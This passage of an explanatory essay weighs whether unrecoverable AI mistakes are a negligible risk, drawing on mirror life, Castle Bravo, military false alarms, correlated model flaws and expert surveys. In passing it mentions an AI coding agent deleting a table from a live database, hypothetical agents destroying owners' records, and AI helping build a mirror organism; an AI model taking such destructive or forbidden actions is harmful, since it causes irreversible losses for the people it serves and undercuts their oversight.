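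A mirror organism would also be difficult to detect. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), which summarises a meeting of British experts, notes that current health surveillance recognises only natural handedness and would miss one. But the same experts said that a mirror bacterium's molecules might fit those of its host too poorly to cause some kinds of disease, and that some existing antibiotics could treat an infection. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and would not survive well.

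| Requirement | How reversed handedness might meet it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | Immune systems in many species might not respond | The mismatch may also weaken the organism's ability to cause disease |
| Too fast or too hidden to stop | Health surveillance would not detect it | Making the organism would take years, which leaves time to stop the work |
| Irreversible | Few natural enemies would limit it, and nobody can treat a whole ecosystem with antibiotics | It might find too little food or lose out to natural bacteria |

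The doubts are connected too. If mirror bacteria grew poorly in nature, they would probably do less damage and be less likely to persist. Someone who assigned a separate probability to each row and multiplied them would miss this connection, whether the bacteria grew well or poorly, because most of the uncertainty is about a single question, how such an organism would interact with natural life.

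### How scientists noticed the danger

Early supporters thought mirror life would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that *Regenesis*, a book by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, proposed it as a contained system that would not interact with other life. The later warning is based on the same property, because natural life can't control an organism it can't affect.

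Chemists pointed out the problem in 1992, but few people took it up. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes one participant, John Glass, as saying that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. According to Tom Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026), the foundation later awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells.

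The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who had been studying the risk with charitable funding, took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman in 2022. Relman consulted leading ecologists and immunologists, hoping one would find a mistake in the argument, but none did. A larger group, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, then tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. In December 2024, 38 researchers published an article in *Science* arguing that nobody should build mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous (Stanford, 2024).

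The main disagreement is about how close the danger is and how much research to restrict. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, thinks making a mirror organism is far beyond present science. His group took nearly four years to synthesise a single mirror-image protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components. Zhu also suggests that mirror bacteria might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins, because the complex sugars on cell surfaces vary more in handedness. He thinks it is too early to restrict basic research, since that could delay useful drugs.

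Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, accept some of this but still conclude that the risks of building the organism far outweigh the benefits. They point out that the anthrax bacterium has a coat made of right-handed amino acids, and that a vaccine based on this coat produced antibodies, so the immune system is not completely defenceless. But part of it would probably still fail, because cells could not cut mirror proteins into the pieces they normally use to alert other immune cells.

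Making a mirror bacterium to see what it does would create the danger being studied, so *Microbial Primer* recommends indirect tests, such as measuring how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients. The results could narrow the range of estimates considerably without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror organism.

By autumn 2026, most institutions that had taken a position on creating mirror organisms were against it. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, calls the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. Think Global Health published a statement from researchers that, to their knowledge, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that there is still no binding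 global ban. Estimates of how long it would take to make a mirror organism range from about ten years to several decades.

### What the warning says about AI mistakes

The history of mirror life is good evidence for the sceptic. People recognised the danger before anyone had built the organism, and many of those with the most to gain from the research gave it up. Imperiale and Casadevall find this reassuring, because the earlier dispute over making viruses more dangerous began only after researchers had made bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals.

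Thirty-two years passed between the first published warning about the hazard and the one that changed policy, and meanwhile several governments funded work in the wrong direction. No harm resulted because the technology was even slower to arrive. Suppose scientists need ten years to recognise a hazard of this kind and 30 years to build it, which leaves 20 years to spare. If AI cut the building time to five years but left the recognition time unchanged, the warning would come five years too late. AI might also speed up the search for hazards, and then the outcome would depend on how much each time was shortened.

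The building time shows some sign of shrinking. The Straits Times reports that in 2026 a University of Minnesota group assembled a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that copied its own genome and divided for a few generations. SpudCell has natural handedness, and researchers in the field don't regard it as alive. But Zhu had proposed that governments consider new rules once the first self-replicating cell is assembled from natural components, and SpudCell brings that point closer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI system could considerably shorten the path to a mirror bacterium.

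Mirror life has become a poor example of an AI mistake in the strict sense. Recent scientific writing includes the 2024 warning, so an AI system trained on it could in principle predict why the harm would occur. If the system helped to build a mirror organism anyway, the result would count as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' test, or as misuse if a user wanted the harm. Mirror life is more useful as a model of a hazard that nobody has recognised yet. The AI system, its users and any reviewers would all lack the same fact about such a hazard, so each approval would add little protection.

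### The lithium in Castle Bravo

In one weapons test, a single wrong assumption defeated several precautions. On March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equivalent to 15 million.

About 60 per cent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which the designers had treated as practically inert. They counted on the rarer lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. But when a fast enough neutron strikes lithium-7, the atom splits into helium and tritium and releases another neutron. The extra tritium increased the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel, which added to the blast and the fallout.

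The danger zone was also too small because planners had prepared for the smaller explosion, and the wind made matters worse. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the zone, and the boat's radio operator died that September. The Americans evacuated the people of Rongelap Atoll about two days after the test. The islanders returned in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining contamination. Nobody could stop the explosion once it had begun. The mistake came close to meeting all three requirements for Rongelap but met only the second for humanity.

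Nick Bostrom discusses the test in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he defines a "type-0" vulnerability as a technology with a hidden risk, whose discovery leads by default to the accidental devastation of civilisation. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a halving of global economic output that lasts more than a decade. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. Bostrom observes that we are fortunate they made their error about lithium-7 and not about the atmosphere.

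Two calculations are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the comparison is not quite fair. The question about the atmosphere received special scrutiny because the stakes were so high, and a large safety margin supported the answer. No technology so far has turned out to be a type-0 vulnerability. Even leaded gasoline, which did hidden harm for decades, left humanity able to recover. Bostrom's category shows that a catastrophe doesn't need a long chain of separate failures if a technology's own effects are severe, fast and permanent, though there may be no such technology to discover.

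### Military use

The second exception is military use. Shah and colleagues think mistakes that cause severe harm are more plausible there because the stakes are extreme and competition may push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. Competition also tightens the coupling, because commanders who believe an enemy system will react within seconds will see a one-minute human review as giving the enemy a minute's advantage. Both sides might prefer that everyone waited, but neither gains by waiting alone.

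Automated weapons have already caused fatal errors in such conditions. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the plane as an incoming missile. The plane's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew could not check the wider picture of what was in the air, and they had about a minute to decide. The system was not AI in the modern sense, but its error arose from missing information, as many AI mistakes do, and the people supervising it lacked the same information.

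Nuclear warning systems work under similar time pressure with far more at stake, since a missile fired from Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and at other command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off and missile crews went on higher alert. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a launch, and established within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. This was the reverse of the error in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where AI models mistook real computers for a simulation.

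The officers succeeded because the sensor data reached them without passing through the faulty computer. This supports the sceptic, since an independent check worked under severe pressure. But a military that brought in AI carelessly could lose that check. If one AI system combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, and officers no longer looked at the original readings, an error in that system would mislead everyone at once.

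In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty with inspections, and Russia is not party to either.

The word "informing" matters because the 1979 alarm arose in the information given to decision-makers, and a human would still have made any decision to retaliate. The American and Chinese statement covers only the decision, so a country could honour it while an AI system assembled the evidence for an attack that was not happening. The three-country pledge is broader, but it does not specify how much checking counts as human control when a leader has only minutes to decide.

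### How much AI work falls in these settings?

A small share of work in extreme settings can dominate the total risk. If s is the share of mistakes that happen in such settings, q the chance that one of those is unrecoverable, and r the chance for all other mistakes, then

risk per mistake = s × q + (1 − s) × r

Suppose, using invented figures, that r is 1 in 100 million and q is 1 in 100 at the scale of a country. If just one mistake in a million happens in an extreme setting, the risk is twice what it would be without those settings. If one in 10,000 does, the risk is about 100 times as high. An estimate of r drawn from office work and programming could be very accurate and still be wrong about the total risk.

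Nobody has published a good measurement of s. The UK government's *AI Adoption Plan* cites a December 2025 survey in which 48.4 per cent of respondents in the life sciences used AI. The survey measured how many respondents use AI, not their share of AI work, and most of their work involves tasks such as finding drugs or improving diagnoses, which could hardly create a new form of life by accident. Military work is even harder to measure because much of it is secret. The share is probably very small, but the calculation shows that we need a more precise estimate.

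### Can people keep AI out of them?

Shah and colleagues propose keeping AI out of extreme settings. This is most realistic for the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because few people are involved, the boundary is easy to state, and leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision with humans. It is less realistic for warning, targeting and air defence, where speed is the main attraction of AI and each government suspects that its rivals will use it.

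In research, people can only avoid a hazard they have recognised. Mirror life is a recognised hazard, but the policy on it still has gaps. On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms as part of a policy on high-risk biology. The policy generally does not prohibit purely computational work, even to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make what was designed. Privately funded laboratories that receive no federal money are encouraged to follow similar procedures but don't have to.

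Drawing the line between design and construction makes sense for AI. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, so people have time to review it before anything is built, much as Railway's 48-hour delay gives customers time to cancel a deletion. Useful research can also continue. However, the protection depends on how good the review is, and the 2019 meeting shows that experts can overlook a danger outside their field. The American policy requires institutional reviewers to have expertise in the life sciences, but a panel for AI-designed organisms would also need people from fields the project's supporters had not thought to consult.

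A ban also changes who does the remaining work. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that prevention has to cover every country and group capable of the work. It calls for openness, because secrecy is unworkable and destabilising, and for cooperation with China, because an effort limited to allies could provoke the competition that everyone needs to avoid. Suppose a ban ended 90 per cent of the work in a dangerous field but drove the rest into secret laboratories, where each mistake was five times as likely to be unrecoverable. The risk would fall by half instead of by 90 per cent. The ban would still be worth having, but an estimate that assumed full compliance would miss the remaining risk.

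## Counting the opportunities and allowing for error in the estimate

The calculations so far give the chance that a single mistake is unrecoverable. The chance over a year also depends on exposure, the number of occasions on which an AI system could make the mistake. If each mistake has a probability p of being unrecoverable, and AI systems make N independent mistakes in a year, the chance of at least one unrecoverable mistake is

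1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is close to N × p as long as N × p is small.

Here is an example at the scale of humanity, in which every input is invented. AI systems make a million consequential errors a year, and one error in a billion has an impact large enough to threaten humanity. The chance that an error is too fast or too hidden to stop is 0.1, and the chance that it is irreversible is 0.01. If the requirements are independent, the annual risk is

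1,000,000 × 0.000000001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million. If they overlap completely, so that every error this large also meets the other two, the last two figures drop out and the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. Over a century, the first figure adds up to about 1 in 10,000 and the second to nearly 1 in 10.

Growth in the use of AI can matter as much as dependence between the conditions. Suppose the risk is 1 in a million this year and the number of errors doubles every year. If the chance that each error is unrecoverable stays the same, the total risk over ten years is about 1 in 1,000. If engineers halve that chance every year, the total is 1 in 100,000.

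### How fast exposure is growing

OpenAI's Codex, an agent for programming and office work, had 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026). In July, Codex and its sister product ChatGPT Work together had about 10 million users, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Doubles Agentic User Base as Cheaper Chinese Models Threaten US Dominance*. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts Codex at 20 million in late August, though that may include ChatGPT Work.

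People are also giving agents more to do. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an analysis of Codex usage by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues for OpenAI, found that more than 10 per cent of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. It also found that the share of individual users who hand over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Exposure has therefore probably grown faster than the number of users.

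These figures count people, not errors. One company's agents have 20 million users, so a million consequential errors a year would be one for every 20 of them, and the invented figure of a million could easily be too low. If each user had one such error a year, the two estimates would rise to 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 50.

That adjustment assumes the extra errors are as dangerous as the others, which is doubtful. Help Net Security reports that office workers are adopting Codex more than three times as fast as software developers, often to produce reports and spreadsheets. Errors in such work add to N but hardly at all to the risk to humanity, so it is safer to calculate N × p separately for ordinary and extreme settings and add the results.

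### Why copies of one model are not separate trials

Millions of people use the same few AI models, and every copy of a model has the same flaws. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating very rare disasters, describes a similar problem in computer hardware. An arithmetic error in Intel's Pentium chip affected between 3 and 5 million processors. Repeating a calculation on a second Pentium would not reveal the error, because the second chip had it too.

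Suppose a million copies of an agent each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying their owner's records. If the copies fail independently, about one owner a year loses their records, and more than ten almost never do so in the same year. If a shared flaw makes them all fail together, no one loses records in most years, but about once in a million years, all million owners lose them at the same time.

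Each owner's risk and the average number of losses are the same in both cases. But outside experts who can help one firm recover can't help a million at once. With a shared flaw, losses that would otherwise be unrecoverable only for single firms may therefore be unrecoverable for a whole country.

An analyst who assesses errors one at a time will miss this, because losing one set of records doesn't threaten a country. The shared flaw has to count as one error with the combined impact of all the copies. The number of opportunities is then closer to the number of new models and updates than to the number of tasks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers release 50 models and updates a year, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a flaw that leads to unrecoverable harm. The annual risk is then 50 in a million, which is 50 times the estimate for a million independent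 errors.

A sceptic can reply that copies receive different tasks, so a shared flaw will usually appear in one place first, and a single correction then repairs every copy. This is an advantage over human error, since one clerk's lesson doesn't reach all the others. But it doesn't help when one event triggers the flaw in every copy at once. If thousands of trading agents misread the same news, they may all sell within the same minute.

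Supervision can also fail in several places at once. About half of Codex users now run more than one task at a time, up from less than a third in mid-April 2026, according to Help Net Security. A user watching one agent may miss errors by all the others.

### How little a clean record proves

No AI mistake has yet caused a catastrophe for humanity. To see how much this proves, suppose that a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is roughly

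3 / n

which is the 95 per cent upper bound. If 300 parachutes all open in a test, the chance that the next one fails could still be as high as 1 in 100.

Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If catastrophes happened at an average rate of 0.75 a year, or three every four years, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of four years without one. Four years without a catastrophe therefore can't exclude that rate by themselves. Almost everyone thinks the rate is lower, but they rely on other evidence. To show from the record alone that the rate is below 1 in a million a year, we would need three million years without a catastrophe.

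Counting errors instead of years doesn't lower the upper bound. At a million errors a year, AI systems would have made 4 million in four years, so the upper bound is 3 catastrophes per 4 million errors. Multiplying that rate by next year's million errors gives 0.75 again. If exposure is growing, the record is even weaker evidence. Suppose the number of errors has doubled every year, from 1 million to 8 million, and reaches 16 million next year. AI systems would have made 15 million errors so far, and the upper bound for next year would be 3.2 catastrophes.

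Shared flaws weaken the evidence further, because many of the trials repeat one another. The formula that turned six AI judges into about 1.9 independent ones is a rough guide to the effect. If a million tasks have an average correlation of only 0.001, they provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent tasks, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 1,000.

A flaw can also stay hidden until conditions change. Ord and colleagues mention a search program in the standard libraries of the Java programming language that people had used for nine years before anyone found an error. The error appeared only with very large lists, so years of successful searches through short lists were no evidence that it would work on long ones. Similarly, an agent's good record on small tasks may be weak evidence of what it will do once it manages a whole company's systems.

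Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so any observer will find no past extinction, whether the danger is small or people have been lucky.

### Near misses and engineering knowledge

Counting near misses can provide much stronger evidence than counting only catastrophes, because near misses are more common. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only if a last safeguard fails, and that it fails one time in 100 when everything else has already gone wrong. There should then be about 99 near misses for every catastrophe. Four years without either would limit their combined rate to 0.75 a year, and so the rate of catastrophes to 0.0075 a year, which is a hundred times lower than the limit from counting only catastrophes over the same four years.

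This works only if people would notice a near miss and if the figure of one in 100 is right. A safeguard that has worked in ordinary tests may be much less reliable after everything else has failed.

Smaller disasters can test an estimate too, as Ord and colleagues point out. The sceptic's first calculation gave a 1 in 100,000 chance that a consequential mistake is unrecoverable for the firm. At that rate, a million such mistakes a year should cause about ten firms a loss they can't repair, such as ruined data. If a complete count found 100 cases, at least one of the sceptic's figures would be badly wrong, and we would have less reason to trust the same reasoning about humanity.

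Knowing how a system works can support stronger conclusions than any count of trials. If an agent can write to only one folder, an engineer can conclude that it won't delete the rest of the company's files without first running a million clean trials. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review established methods for organising such knowledge and show how to adapt them to advanced AI. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could produce it. An event tree starts with one fault and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. With both methods, the analyst has to write down the paths to disaster, so other people can look for missing ones.

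Touzet and colleagues also find that current work on AI risk consists of ability tests, safety arguments and partial numerical studies that don't yet fit together. And engineers can be mistaken, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb were when they left a reaction out of their calculations.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues argue that for very small probabilities this assumption can matter more than the calculation. Their formula is

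P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Take the independent estimate of 1 in a million a year. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the reasoning is wrong, perhaps because the requirements overlap completely, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000051

or about 1 in 20,000, which is roughly 50 times the original estimate. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility that the sceptic has reasoned badly. Making the first figure even smaller would hardly change the total. If the sceptic's answer were 1 in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in 20,000.

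The effect matters only for very low estimates. If the original estimate had been 10 per cent, the same doubts would have changed it by half a percentage point.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- The theory may be inadequate. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactivity produces heat inside it.
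- The model may leave out something that the theory covers, as it did at Castle Bravo. A sceptic who treats connected requirements as independent makes an error of this kind.
- The calculation may be wrong. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Such flaws are fairly common even in careful work. One study cited in the paper estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Another found errors, mostly from rounding and copying, in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Many of these errors would not have changed a paper's conclusion, so neither figure is a direct estimate of how often a safety argument fails.

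Particle physics offers a closer comparison. Before a new American collider started up, physicists calculated that its chance of producing matter that would destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but anyone alive to observe the Earth would find that it had survived, however high the risk had been. Their corrected calculation put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year. So a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and the chance of disaster may be very low even if the reasoning is wrong.

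Extremely small estimates are the most vulnerable to this criticism, because no person or group can be sure enough of having made no mistake to justify them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ of a black hole disaster.

A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't depend on the first. The collider analysis that Mangano co-wrote argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate would keep their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would take too long to consume the Earth. In the AI example, suppose a second argument also supports the estimate of 1 in a million and has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25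 per cent, and the total risk falls from 51 in a million to about 3.5 in a million. But if both arguments assume that the backups are reliable, they are not independent, because a mistake in that assumption would undermine both.

### Can this argument inflate any risk?

The chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one are both guesses. Anyone could make almost any risk look alarming by choosing them freely. The table starts from the same estimate of 1 in a million and changes only those two guesses.

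| Chance that the reasoning is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk | Compared with the original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 51 in a million | 51 times |
| 20% | 1 in 100 | About 2,000 in a million | About 2,000 times |

Ord and colleagues consider whether their argument would rule out even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. This reply works for the pencil, but not for cases where a mechanism is conceivable and nobody knows how likely it is.

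They also apply the argument to their own method. In their example, a report puts a risk at 1 in a billion, and their method raises the estimate to 1 in a million. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure that the method is wrong should estimate the risk at about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities by comparing AI with the Challenger space shuttle. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on, and decision-makers often have only experts' qualitative judgement. The paper answers the worry about tiny probabilities by arguing that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer is weak here because those claims concern AI in general, while the sceptic argues that mistakes are a much smaller danger.

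The formula is most useful for showing how confident the sceptic has to be. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the reasoning fails. The total then stays below about 2 in a million only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. A sceptic who wants others to accept the original figure should be able to explain why the argument is that reliable, or why the risk would be low even if it failed. A critic should likewise describe a plausible way for the unrecoverable mistake to happen, not merely say that anything is possible.

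### What experts estimate

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about catastrophes from unreliable AI separately from those caused by misalignment or misuse. They questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025 in a Delphi study, where participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

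The relevant one of the 24 risk categories is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers AI systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions" and so make errors with significant consequences. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 listed this one among their areas of expertise.

The survey, run by the research group MIT FutureTech with the University of Queensland, asked participants how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy or privacy.

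The participants gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. Unreliability was not among the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent, so its average rating was between 5 and 10 per cent, or roughly 1 to 2 per cent a year. Under the same assumption, they rated misalignment at 9 per cent, and weapons and cyberattacks at 12 per cent.

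These ratings are at least 10,000 times higher than the sceptic's 1 in a million, but they describe a much less extreme event. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.02% of the $550 trillion at the top of Stix and colleagues' economic scale, and it could be reversible.

The survey estimates also warrant caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. The published survey figures are also averages, which a few high answers can dominate. If nine people say 1 per cent and one says 50 per cent, the average is 5.9 per cent.

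The categories also don't exactly match the definition of a mistake. One participant illustrated misalignment with a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database, which others might call a mistake. The category for dangerous capabilities includes harm from system failures, and the one for false information includes errors that an AI system spreads inadvertently. An analyst can't simply add these ratings together, because the categories overlap and the risks are connected, as the researchers note in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

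The written comments are more informative about where the danger lies. One participant thought that unreliable AI could cause a catastrophe if it supported critical national infrastructure or defence systems with no fallback. That claim covers only a few settings, and the risk could still be very low everywhere else.

### Three meanings of "negligible"

People who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether the risk is negligible, because the word has at least three meanings.

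"Negligible" can mean that the risk is below a fixed safety standard. According to MIT Sloan, Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, says a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. Even 1 in a million can be too high. Ord and colleagues use an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths from running a collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. The RobotCorp safety case has a limit of 1 in 40,000, which would allow a much higher risk, although that case concerns a single company. A sceptic who uses "negligible" in this sense has to say which standard applies, preferably before making the estimate.

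"Too unlikely to matter" can also mean that the risk is small beside other risks from AI. Shah and colleagues reason this way when they leave mistakes out of their research plan, and a laboratory with limited time does have to set priorities. But a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, though small beside one of 1 in 10, would still be alarming if the harm were the collapse of civilisation. The specialists in the Delphi study also saw a smaller gap between mistakes and misalignment than Shah and colleagues do, at least for the study's lower threshold of harm. They rated misalignment at 9 per cent and unreliability at at least half that.

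Finally, "too unlikely to matter" can mean that reducing the risk would cost more than it is worth. Suppose that an unrecoverable mistake would cost humanity $550 trillion, not counting the value of the lives lost or of future generations. Halving an annual risk of 1 in a million would then be worth about $275 million a year. Halving an annual risk of 1 in 20,000 would be worth about $14 billion a year, and halving one of 1 in 1,000 would be worth about $275 billion a year.

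Whether the risk matters in this sense also depends on the measure being considered. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so their ratings can't answer that question. Keeping backups out of an agent's reach is cheap and prevents ordinary losses, so a firm has good reason to do it even if the sceptic is right about catastrophes. Keeping AI agents out of a whole industry would cost far more, so that decision could depend on whether the risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000.
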